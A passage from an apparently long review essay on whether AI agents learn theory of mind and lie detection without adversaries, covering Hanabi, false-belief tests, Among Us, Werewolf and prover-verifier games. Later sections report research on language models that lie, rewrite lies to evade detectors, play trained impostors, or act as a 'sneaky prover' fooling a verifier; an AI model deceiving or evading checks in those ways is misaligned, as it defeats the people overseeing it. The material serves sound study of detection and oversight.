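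Cross-environment cooperation, a method from 2025, varies the kitchen instead of the partner by training an agent through self-play across a huge number of randomly generated layouts. The agent then worked better with real people in unfamiliar kitchens than agents trained with competing methods. A code that depends on one kitchen's layout is no use in the next, so the agent has to learn more general habits, such as getting out of the way. As with Sokoban and hide-and-seek, variety in the environment led to skills that one might have expected to require an opponent.

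### Language models as partners

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) had 17 language models play Hanabi in teams of two to five. The strongest models, including o3, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged about 15 to 18 points when a program listed what each card could still be. Most models that didn't reason at length before answering scored below 10. Experienced humans score about 18 to 23, depending on team size. The best models were around the bottom quarter of 80,699 human games. All 17 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

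Some of the gap comes from errors in tracking what each player knows. When the models had to keep this record themselves, o3's score fell by 1.2 points on average, and the scores of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by about 3.7. A model that loses track of which card a hint referred to will play badly even if it can infer why players give hints.

Unlike the self-play agents' scores, the mixed teams' scores didn't collapse. In the version where models keep their own notes, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3 and teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9. Replacing one o4-mini with Grok 3 Mini raised a team's score by about 1.7. But this evidence comes from a single pair of models, and both were trained on large amounts of human text, so they probably interpreted hints in similar ways from the start.

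Ramesh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on Hanabi. Imitating games by stronger models raised its score by only about one point. Reinforcement learning helped much more. The model chose moves in recorded situations and received a reward based on how highly o3 had rated each move. Ramesh and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Before | After |
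|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, with the possible cards listed | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| Hanabi, with the model's own notes | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Group guessing game, games won | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Questions about events in very long texts | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| Following instructions | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| Competition mathematics | 48.7% | 50.0% |

The first row is an improvement of 156%. The model also got better at the guessing game, in which ten copies each name a number and try to make the total match a hidden target. They are told only whether the total was too high or too low, so each copy has to allow for the others' corrections as well as its own. With 200 games before and after, a 12-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and a repeat gave an 11-point difference.

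The evidence that cooperation caused the improvement is weaker. The model never trained with a live partner, and its reward came from a stronger model's judgement, so the training was closer to distillation than to learning through teamwork. There was no comparison with similar training on a competitive game or a puzzle. That comparison could matter a lot, because Yuan and colleagues' tic-tac-toe specialist improved at a small version of Hanabi almost as much as their Hanabi specialist did. The gains on long texts suggest that part of what the model learned was to keep better track of what had happened.

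### Inference or a code?

All this could be evidence that cooperation teaches agents to reason about other minds, or only that it teaches them a code. An agent that has learned a code knows which action a signal calls for without considering why anyone would send it, while an agent that infers works out what its partner must have seen to make that choice, as Ben did.

Plain self-play seems mostly to teach agents a shared code. Their near-perfect scores depended on partners who used the same arbitrary signals, whereas reasoning about a partner's knowledge should also work with partners from other training runs.

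Off-belief learning is better evidence for inference. From level 2 upwards, an agent uses its partner's choices to update its beliefs about cards it can't see, and those beliefs remain accurate with partners it hasn't trained with. Its training has no adversary at any of the five entry points. The agent learns from the rules, a shared score and its own play, without human games or labels from a program that trained competitively. So the strict claim that theory of mind requires an adversarial signal is false, at least for this modest form.

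This form of inference is modest because the designers decided how the agent should interpret other players. The agent applies the same assumptions to every partner and doesn't learn what each one is like. People learn about their partners all the time, and may even settle on new conventions halfway through a game. Hu and colleagues list this among the abilities their method lacks. A good test would pair an agent with someone who uses an unusual but consistent code and count the hints the agent needs to learn it.

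Researchers can ask language models directly what they think a hint means. In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had the hinter write down the reason for each hint and predict how the receiver would interpret it. The receiver wrote down its own interpretation, and another language model judged how well the statements matched. Across 14 models, average game scores correlated at 0.76 with how well receivers identified the reason for a hint and at 0.58 with how well hinters predicted the receiver's interpretation.

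Liang and colleagues conclude that understanding a partner's reasons matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret one's own. The two correlations are too close to establish that with only 14 models. A generally more capable model would do better at both the game and the explanations, so the correlation doesn't show that the inferences caused the good play. But the models often identified the reason behind a hint, which is hard to explain if they had only memorised responses to signals.

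I think inference and code partly complement each other. Human experts also use elaborate conventions, and telling DeepSeek-R1 about them nearly doubled its score with the human stand-ins. A convention saves effort, but a player falls back on inference when the convention doesn't cover a situation or the partner doesn't know it. Cooperation can teach both, but ordinary self-play gives an agent little reason to learn inference.

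### What a partner never teaches

Cooperation gives an agent plenty of practice with others' ignorance and honest mistakes. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, Ben may wrongly believe that his card is playable, and Ann may need to use a hint to correct him. Psychologists' false-belief tests for children involve the same kind of mistake. But Ann never has a reason to give Ben a false belief. Liang and colleagues chose Hanabi partly because it lacks the deception found in poker and in Werewolf, a party game about hidden traitors.

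Hanabi's rules forbid false hints, but a true hint can still mislead. Suppose Ann were an opponent who gained whenever Ben lost a life. She might point out his green card 10% of the time when it was playable and 90% of the time when it wasn't. Ben's calculation becomes:

P(playable | hint) = (0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.9) ≈ 0.04

Ben hears the same true statement and uses the same rule, but should now be almost certain that the card isn't playable. An agent that has played only with partners may do this arithmetic correctly and still get the wrong answer, because it has never encountered a player whose hints follow that pattern.

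Training with a wider range of partners would solve only part of the problem. A clumsy partner who gives hints at random would teach Ben to ignore the choice of hint and go back to 25%. To get from 25% to 4%, he has to consider that Ann may want him to be wrong. He would also have to learn to hide what he knows, which Hanabi gives him no reason to do because it never hurts the team when a partner finds out.

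## Can theory of mind be learned from text?

In Hanabi nobody gains by misleading a partner, but human writing is full of people who mislead each other or are mistaken. A language model is trained on examples of both as it learns to predict the next word, so it might learn to track beliefs without playing with or against anyone.

### Where will Sally look?

Psychologists often use a false-belief test to check whether a child understands beliefs. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where she will look for the marble.

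Sally didn't see the marble move, so she will look in the basket. A child who answers "in the box" has given the marble's location instead of Sally's belief about it. Children usually start to get this right at about four.

Suppose the same story appears in a model's training text, and the model has to predict the word after "Sally reached into the". A model that tracks only where objects are will predict "box", but the next word is "basket", so training makes "basket" more likely in similar stories. Across millions of novels, letters and court reports, a model that tracks what each character has seen should predict better than one that doesn't.

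It is uncertain how often ordinary text requires such a record. Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, argue that much of a model's training data, such as news articles, probably doesn't. They had a program generate 1,000 random stories in which people enter rooms, leave them and move objects. In at least 78% of the stories, every question about beliefs had the same answer whichever character it concerned, so a reader could answer correctly without tracking who believed what. But writers don't arrange events at random, and they often tell a story because it involves a misunderstanding, so the random stories may understate how useful text is for learning theory of mind.

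### High scores and easy failures

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2024) tested models on 40 new false-belief tasks. Each task had eight versions, including controls in which the character knew the truth, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do, and GPT-3.5 solved 20%.

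*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 1,907 people on five kinds of test. GPT-4 did at least as well as people on false beliefs, irony, hints and stories about misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, apparently because it tended not to commit to an answer.

Other researchers had already found that such results could be fragile. After Kosinski released an early version of his work in 2023, Ullman (2023) replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. In one of the original stories, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and a woman who has never seen the bag reads the label. A version of GPT-3 correctly answered that she expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered "chocolate", although she could now see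 the popcorn.

FANToM, another test from 2023, uses conversations that people join and leave, so some miss what others heard. It contains several kinds of question about the same belief, and models did poorly when they had to answer all of them consistently.

Newer models are much harder to mislead. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini, which all reason before they answer. The models got full marks on the Sally-Anne stories, apart from one mistake by Grok 3 Mini. They then answered 14 new questions based on seven of Ullman's kinds of alteration, and averaged 91% of the available marks on five of those kinds.

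Reasoning seems to help. Claude scored 100% on those five kinds with reasoning on and 70% with it off. In one story, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

The models failed almost completely on the other two kinds of story. In one of these stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu would presumably see the flower when he walked back into the room, but Claude called the story a "classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that a model has to picture the scene to get this right. A model that only recognised a familiar plot would probably also give Claude's answer.

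*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, provides further evidence of both the progress and the weakness. It tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice items covering 46 kinds of task. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored between 45% and 55%, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, scored above 80%. Many questions like those in older benchmarks are now too easy to separate the best models.

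But on questions about what another person can perceive, the median accuracy was only about 20%. That is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that the models tended to choose particular wrong answers. Tong and colleagues told the models to reply with just the letter of an answer, which left little room for reasoning and may have lowered the scores. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the gap may since have narrowed.

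### Knowing that it will be rock

These tests measure whether a model can answer questions about somebody. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this literal theory of mind: the ability to predict what another agent will do, or what it believes or wants. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to that agent. They measure the two separately:

literal error = share of the other player's moves that the model predicts wrongly

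functional shortfall = (what the best response would earn against this player) − (what the model earns)

Models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents that always made the same throw. The best response wins every round and earns 1 point each time. A model that wins 40 rounds, ties 30 and loses 30 earns 10 points instead of 100, a shortfall of 0.9 points per round. Throwing at random gives an average shortfall of 1 point per round.

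| Player | Opponent's throws predicted correctly | Shortfall per round | Shortfall if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Simple program that keeps a table of past results | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 predicted nearly all of its opponent's throws, as opponent modelling requires. But it made almost no use of these predictions when choosing its own throws, which were hardly better than random.

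Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what its opponent was about to throw, but this didn't fully solve the problem, as the model still fell 0.24 short per round. They attribute this to difficulty reasoning over a long history of play. If they are right, part of the gap comes from a general weakness that has little to do with understanding other minds.

By contrast, the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 exploited fixed opponents as well as the simple program did, although the predictions it gave when asked were much worse. It did badly against a tit-for-tat opponent, whose throw depends in a fixed way on the model's previous one. Its shortfall was 0.91 per round, compared with 0.22 for the simple program, and it predicted only 39% of the opponent's throws correctly.

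All these models are old, and 2026 models may do much better. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October survey, still discusses the split as a "knowing-doing gap".

### Practising on belief questions

The same split appears in stories. Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk for a customer, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk while Noor isn't looking. A model may correctly report that Noor believes the jug holds oat milk but fail to use that belief when predicting what she will do.

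*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva et al., 2026) trained small models to connect the two steps. Before answering, the model writes a rule such as "if Noor believes the jug contains oat milk, she will use it for the latte". Reinforcement learning then rewards the correct answer and the right format. Across five models and four benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 45.5% to 74.2%.

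However, supervised training on the answers alone, without any rules, reached 66.7%. Nearly three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on writing out a link between belief and action. The test questions also came from the same benchmarks as the training questions, so a model could have improved by learning patterns specific to those benchmarks.

Another result looks more like real generalisation. *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) used reinforcement learning on questions about nested beliefs. A third-order question concerns what one person thinks a second thinks a third thinks, and a fourth-order question adds another person. After training on questions up to the third order, a model with only half a billion parameters improved from 24% to 86% accuracy on fourth-order questions.

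Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, give a reason to doubt this. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the same kind of nested-belief stories, again only up to the third order. It then scored 73% on first-order questions and 94% on fourth-order ones. A model that had learned to follow beliefs should do worse on longer chains. All the stories came from templates, and the model probably learned a pattern in them that is more useful on longer chains.

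They also tested whether training on one benchmark helped with others:

| Training | Hi-ToM (nested beliefs) | FANToM (conversations) | ExploreToM (adversarial stories) | OpenToM (never used in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but prompted to reason | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% |
| Hi-ToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% |
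| All three | 81.2% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 59.4% |

Every model did very well on the kind of test it was trained on and gained almost nothing on OpenToM. The gains didn't even carry over to new questions about the same conversations. The model trained on FANToM's yes-or-no questions scored 41% when asked to list the characters who knew a given piece of information, slightly below its 43% before training.

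These models are small, and each dataset supplied only 900 training examples. Larger models trained on far more varied text do well on many kinds of belief task, so the failure may come more from narrow training data than from learning through text.

### When an adversary picks the stories

ExploreToM, the method that Sclar and colleagues introduced, searches for stories that a chosen model gets wrong:

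1. A program builds a story out of simple actions, such as entering a room, moving an object or telling someone a secret. It records what every character knows after each action.
2. It writes questions from that record, so it knows the right answers, and puts them to the target model.
3. It gives each unfinished story a score, which is the model's accuracy plus a small penalty if the story is unlikely to develop into one of the required kind.
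4. It extends the stories with the lowest scores, a few actions at a time, and repeats the process.

If two unfinished stories have the same penalty, the search continues with the one about which the model answers fewer questions correctly. The search found types of story on which GPT-4o's accuracy was 9%.

The search is an adversary because it succeeds when the target model fails. But its role is to design training tasks, and the learner answers questions about Anne and Beth without having to predict what the search will do next. The search also did not adapt to the learner. Sclar and colleagues ran it against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, then trained one with 8 billion on a fixed set of the results.

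That training raised the smaller model's score from 68% to 95% on ToMi, a benchmark of Sally-Anne stories, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM. Its score on BigToM, which also covers what people do because of their beliefs, rose from 75% to 81%. Its score on FANToM stayed near zero, perhaps because the conversations in that benchmark are much longer than the training stories.

It is uncertain how much of this came from the adversary, because there was no control group trained on equally varied stories chosen without regard to the model's mistakes. One experiment suggests that the stories' content mattered. Five models trained on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the stories required tracking different beliefs, and a high share was crucial for doing well on ToMi. A program can select such stories by checking that two characters would answer differently, without knowing which stories a model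 gets wrong.

Besides poor theory of mind, the adversary exploited the model's trouble keeping track of people and objects, which nobody had designed it to target. About half of its questions had the same answer whichever character they concerned, so they tested only this tracking. GPT-4o got 37% of these right, compared with 58% of the questions whose answers depended on the character.

In Sarangi and Salam's results, the model trained on ExploreToM's adversarially selected stories scored 60.0% on OpenToM, and those trained on ordinary examples from Hi-ToM and FANToM both scored 59.9%. On this evidence, adversarial selection gave no advantage on an unfamiliar test. But the three datasets differ in length, style and format, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

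*OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the search with a story generator trained by reinforcement learning. The generator is meant to write stories in which an observer's belief conflicts with the belief the observer attributes to someone else, as when Anne knows the marble is in the box and knows that Sally thinks it is in the basket. It can use lies, one-way mirrors and double bluffs. Small classifiers score each story, with 40% of the reward for this kind of conflict, 30% for the depth of nested beliefs, 15% for deception and the rest for social complexity and changes over time.

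None of the generator's reward depends on the learner's mistakes, although it is described as adversarial. The generator is more like an author told to write difficult stories. The learner, another 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also trained on easier stories before harder ones.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | After OSCToM training |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 64.3% | 79.5% |
| Hi-ToM | 67.8% | 65.3% |
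| BigToM | 86.0% | 89.8% |
| FANToM | 66.0% | 76.0% |

Srishty and colleagues compare their model's 76% on FANToM with the 0.2% that Sclar and colleagues reported for their trained model. The two figures almost certainly use different scoring, since an untrained Llama model of the same size scores 66% in Srishty's paper and 0.3% in Sclar's. Srishty's model therefore gained about 10 points over its untrained baseline. Without a comparison model trained on ordinary stories, we can't tell how much of that gain came from the unusual conflicts and how much from extra training.

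### Does passing the tests mean understanding?

A model can pass a theory of mind test by using a shortcut, a simple rule that gives the right answers without referring to minds. *Mind the gap* (Aru, Labash et al., 2022) describes an experiment in which a weaker agent learned to go for food only when a stronger one couldn't see it. The weaker agent could have produced this apparent perspective-taking with a rule based on the stronger agent's distance and the direction it was facing, without representing what the stronger agent saw.

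Aru and colleagues don't think that finding a shortcut makes an experiment worthless, because people and animals use shortcuts too. Adults fall back on quick rules when they are busy, and researchers have argued for years about whether chimpanzees infer what others are thinking or just respond to cues. On this view, the useful distinction is between an inflexible process and one that also works in new situations.

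By that standard, the objection is strong against the small models trained on one benchmark, whose gains disappeared on unfamiliar tests. It is weaker against large models, which handle most of Ullman's kinds of alteration in newly written stories. De Haan and colleagues also point out that recognising the Sally-Anne plot wouldn't explain these models' progress on other kinds of task. But the flower on the suitcase shows that familiar plots can still mislead large models.

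The format of the tests may also make them too easy. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps, deciding whether and how deeply to consider someone's beliefs, and then working out what those beliefs are. A model asked where Sally thinks her marble is can skip the first step, because the question is already about her beliefs. In conversation, nobody points out that a listener has missed something, so a good score on stories doesn't show that a model will notice when one has.

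### Is it interaction or opposition that text lacks?

Text contains the outcomes of other people's exchanges, but not the consequences of the model's own moves. If the model specifically lacked opposition, it should struggle only in contests. But Riemer and colleagues found the same gap in the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Mixtral predicted 97% of its partner's choices, yet its shortfall was nearly ten times that of the simple program.

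That program learned to exploit a player who always throws rock just by trying throws and recording the results. Its opponent never adapted, so this basic form of functional theory of mind doesn't require adaptive opposition. It may not even require interaction, since the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did equally well and was trained mainly to imitate written solutions to problems such as mathematics.

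Harder cases might require more than text. Wagner and colleagues draw on studies of people and other animals to argue that partners can often manage with shallow reasoning about each other, largely because they share norms and goals. Competition makes it worthwhile to consider what the other side thinks about you. Aru and colleagues recommend varied worlds in which agents sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete, though they don't expect theory of mind to appear from such worlds alone.

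The distilled model's results against tit-for-tat players partly fit this idea. Its shortfall was about a tenth of the simple program's in the battle of the sexes, but four times the simple program's in rock-paper-scissors and 19 times in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to betray the other. However, these results cover only one model and three games, and the simple program coped with all three games without training against an adaptive adversary.

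The clearest thing missing from text, then, is practice at responding to someone who responds to you. An opponent can provide that practice, and so can a partner, as the Hanabi agents showed. An adversarial opponent also has a reason to make your predictions wrong, but none of these experiments includes one. For example, the opponent that always throws rock does so however often the model answers with paper.

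## Can a system learn to detect deception without facing a liar who adapts?

How hard a lie is to spot depends partly on whether the liar knows how the detector works. People who have never heard of the detector tell the usual sorts of lies, and a detector can learn the typical features of those lies from examples. But a liar who has studied the detector can choose a lie that the detector will miss.

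### One cue, before and after the liars find out

Suppose a detector relies on a single cue, such as vagueness about times, which appears in 80% of lies and 20% of truths. It labels a statement a lie if the cue is present and accepts it otherwise. The table shows its results on 100 lies and 100 truths, first with ordinary liars and then with liars who have learned about the cue.

| What the liars do | Lies caught | Truths accepted | Accuracy |
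|---|---|---|---|
| Lie as usual (cue in 80% of lies) | 80 | 80 | 80% |
| Show the cue as often as honest people (20%) | 20 | 80 | 50% |
| Suppress the cue completely | 0 | 80 | 40% |

Liars do the most damage to this detector by suppressing the cue completely, but that would backfire if the detector could be retrained. Only honest people would still show the cue, so a retrained detector could accept the statements that contain it and reject all the others. It would catch all 100 lies and accept 20 of the 100 truths, for an accuracy of 60%. Liars are safest showing the cue exactly as often as honest people do, because then no detector can learn anything from it. More examples of the old lies wouldn't help the detector, since they would only confirm the 80% figure.

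### Cues that cost too much to fake

Some cues remain reliable for telling honest people from liars because liars would lose more by faking them than they would gain from being believed. Economists call this idea signalling.

Suppose a suspect can name a witness to support an alibi. A liar who invents a witness gains 10 points if believed and loses 30 if caught, while a liar who names nobody scores 0. If the police check half of all alibis, inventing a witness has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so liars do better by naming nobody. If the police check only a tenth, the expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so liars name witnesses too, and naming one no longer helps police tell them from honest suspects. Liars break even when police check a quarter of alibis, so checking more often than that keeps the cue useful, even if the police have never studied how liars behave.

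Real liars seem to respond to the risk of being checked. They prefer details that nobody can check, while honest people prefer checkable ones, such as a named companion or a card payment, according to research cited in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025). This cue may survive liars' attempts to adapt, but it is weak. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy of judging statements by their checkable details at about 60%.

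### How well do people do?

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, pooled experiments in which 24,483 people judged statements without special aids or training. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard.

Police officers, judges and other professionals correctly tell lies from truths about 56% of the time on average, which isn't significantly better than everyone else, and researchers have found no clear link between experience and accuracy. Teaching people what to look for doesn't reliably help either. In *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, older adults learned to recognise facial and verbal cues but didn't get better at detecting lies. *I Told You So!* found that people who knew more of the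 valid verbal cues were slightly better at recognising truths but no better at recognising lies. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) concluded that people mostly use reasonable cues but fail because those cues are only weakly related to lying.

These people had all dealt with liars throughout their lives, some professionally, so exposure to adversaries evidently isn't enough to produce a good detector. One likely reason is that people get little feedback, since they seldom find out which statements were lies.

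### Detectors trained on labelled statements

A machine can be trained on examples that are all labelled as true or false. Loconte and colleagues pooled the results of 3,653 models that researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones in text. Average accuracy was 74.4% when lies and truths were equally common. Models were 4.7 percentage points less accurate on average when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Sometimes the drop was much larger, and detectors that could recognise insincere opinions did no better than chance on false statements about people's plans.

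More advanced models have made little difference. Language models fine-tuned on labelled statements did 3.5 points better than simple statistical methods, while large language models, which were mostly just prompted, did 1.2 points worse. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the newest models are missing. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) reports that general AI models do slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends, but reach nearly 80% on real trials, where researchers often infer who lied from the court's decision.

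Experts who analyse statements by hand reach about 70% accuracy, so Loconte and colleagues suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75% for every method that works from words alone. Better data might change that ceiling, since only 12% of the reports used verifiable statements. The data can also make detectors look better than they are. In the most reused datasets, the genuine hotel reviews come from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid crowd workers, so a model can score well by telling the two groups of writers apart.

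Lie detection has worked better on AI. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes a detector that asks a language model a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, then uses the answers to classify whether it lied. The detector was trained only on GPT-3.5 instructed to lie about facts, yet it also worked on other models, on models fine-tuned to lie, and on lies in a sales scenario. So training on one kind of lie can carry over to others, at least when the liars aren't trying to beat the detector.

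### When the liar knows the detector

Kleinberg and colleagues measured the effect of tailoring a lie to its audience. One detector was a program that counts words, and the other was a group of people who rated only how detailed each statement was. Rating detail works better than asking people directly whether they believe a statement. GPT-4o then rewrote each lie to fool one detector or the other, using a description of how that detector made decisions.

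| Lies | Accuracy of the word-counting program | Gap between people's ratings of truths and lies (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 0.30 |
| Rewritten to fool people | 63% | −0.04 |
| Rewritten to fool the program | 51% | 0.36 |

Each attack reduced the targeted detector's performance to chance but did not weaken the other detector. Combining detectors that use different cues might therefore help until a liar learns about both.

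In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) gave the attackers live feedback. People and the language model Llama 3.3 had up to ten attempts to make a lie look true or a truth look false, and saw the detector's verdict and confidence after each one. The detector, a fine-tuned language model, was 78% accurate overall, and the attackers worked only on statements it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence. The detector correctly classified 48% of the people's final versions and 46% of Llama's. Llama was bad at making truths look false, but the detector caught only 9% of its rewritten lies.

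In both experiments, the liars adapted while the detectors stayed the same. The experiments show how fragile ordinary training is, but not whether training against such liars would fix it.

### Finding the spies in Avalon

Hidden-role games let both sides learn. In Avalon, three of the five players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies know which side everyone is on, but in the Resistance only Merlin does. The group votes on who should go on each mission, and a spy who goes can secretly make it fail. The spies win if three missions fail, or if three succeed and they then identify Merlin. Otherwise, the Resistance wins.

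*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that learned Avalon through self-play, using the regret-minimisation method from poker. DeepRole ignores everything the players say and keeps a probability for each of the 60 possible role assignments. After every vote and mission, it raises the probability of assignments that make those actions likely. If two players go on a mission that fails, DeepRole rules out every assignment in which both are in the Resistance.

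DeepRole was trained without data from human games, but it did well with people on a public website. A DeepRole agent that joined four humans won 60.0% of its games, compared with 48.1% for a human in the same position. On the Resistance team, which has to find the spies, the figures were 51.4% and 40.3%, but DeepRole played only 37 games on that team, so that gap could be luck.

Signalling helps explain how a program that ignores conversation can catch liars. A spy can easily claim to be honest, but one who lets every mission succeed to look honest will usually lose. Votes and missions are therefore more trustworthy evidence than speeches.

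Serrino and colleagues showed that DeepRole played worse without its deduction step or a special layer in its network. They didn't test it without self-play, so their experiment can't show whether it needed an opponent that learned. Small versions of Avalon don't require one in principle, because exact calculation can find the best play for both sides. *Hidden-Role Games* (2023) reports exact solutions for several versions with up to six players.

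### Listening, speaking and a trained impostor

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) reports a more revealing experiment, which used a text version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. When somebody reports a body, the players talk and then vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the impostor.

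Each player is a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The crewmates can learn from three signals:

- Winning: a crewmate gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus rewards for completing tasks.
- Listening: between messages, the program asks each crewmate who the impostor is and trains it towards the right answer.
- Speaking: a crewmate earns a reward when its message makes the crew more confident about the true impostor. If three crewmates give the impostor probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 after it, the reward is 0.5.

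Untrained crewmates won less than 20% of games. Training with the winning signal alone raised this considerably, but the crewmates still voted more or less at random. Adding the listening signal made a large difference. The speaking signal added little, perhaps because crewmates that had learned to listen were already sharing their suspicions. With all three signals, crewmates won twice as often as with the winning signal alone.

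The impostor in these runs was frozen, and nobody had trained it to deceive. So the crewmates got most of their skill from being told who the impostor was, without facing a liar who adapted to them.

Sarkar and colleagues then added a liar that adapts. They trained impostors to win and to make the crew less confident about the truth, trained new crewmates against them, and repeated the process. The impostors learned to accuse other players and to copy the way crewmates talk, which sometimes fooled the crewmates. But the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% after only a few rounds of training. Even the crewmates that had trained only against the frozen impostor did fairly well against an impostor trained to beat them.

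This is good evidence that a detector can resist an adapting liar without practising against one, but the game may have made detection easier. A crewmate who sees a murder, or sees someone walking away from the body, has evidence that no speech can change. The impostors were also weak models, and a better liar might have fooled the crewmates. And crewmates can win by finishing their tasks, so a win doesn't always mean they caught an impostor.

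A failure during development shows how an adapting impostor can help. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which was always the impostor. They won almost every game this way, although any impostor that knew the rule could have beaten it by staying silent too. The rule was a private code like the ones in Hanabi. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by freezing one crewmate, so the others couldn't rely on a code that crewmate hadn't learned.

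### Villagers against unfamiliar wolves

Werewolf, also known as Mafia, has less physical evidence. A few players are secretly wolves, and the villagers have to identify them mainly from what people say and how they vote. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on this game and several similar ones.

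Rewarding a model only for winning was unreliable. In Werewolf, its average reward peaked at 0.88, where 1 means winning every game, but ended at 0.38. A win depends on so many players and decisions that it is weak evidence of which suspicion was right. Rewarding a model for naming the hidden roles worked much better. One model read transcripts of unfinished games and guessed each player's side, without facing a live liar. Training raised its accuracy from about 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf.

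The researchers then trained the whole village in nine-player games, with rewards for correct suspicions and for getting others to vote accordingly. Against wolves played by nine other language models, these villagers won between 72% and 96% of games.

Nobody had trained those wolves to beat these villagers, so the result measures average performance against unfamiliar liars. The win rates may also overstate how well the villagers detect lies. Their role guesses scored only 0.52 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 means naming every wolf and nobody else, so part of their success probably came from voting together. Because all the villagers were copies of one trained model, they may have partly learned to notice who didn't sound like them, much as the silent crewmates did. Adding a few villagers played by other models would test this.

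Self-play has produced less clear results. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, had a single model play every role in Werewolf and rewarded whichever side won. Villagers who survived to the end recognised deception in 51% of cases, compared with 34% for villagers who were eliminated. This suggests that recognising deception is useful in the game, but it doesn't show that self-play taught the skill, because the same trained model played both groups.

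### A verifier trained against a cheat

A wrong solution to a mathematics problem can deceive too, if somebody writes it to look right. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a small model, the verifier, to catch such solutions from a much larger one, the prover. They used school mathematics problems with known answers and repeated these steps:

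1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In the first round, it sees only the ordinary mistakes of an untrained prover.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. When it is helpful, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. When it is sneaky, it earns reward for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Training stops when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Solutions from both then go into the data for the next verifier, which starts again from the original weights.

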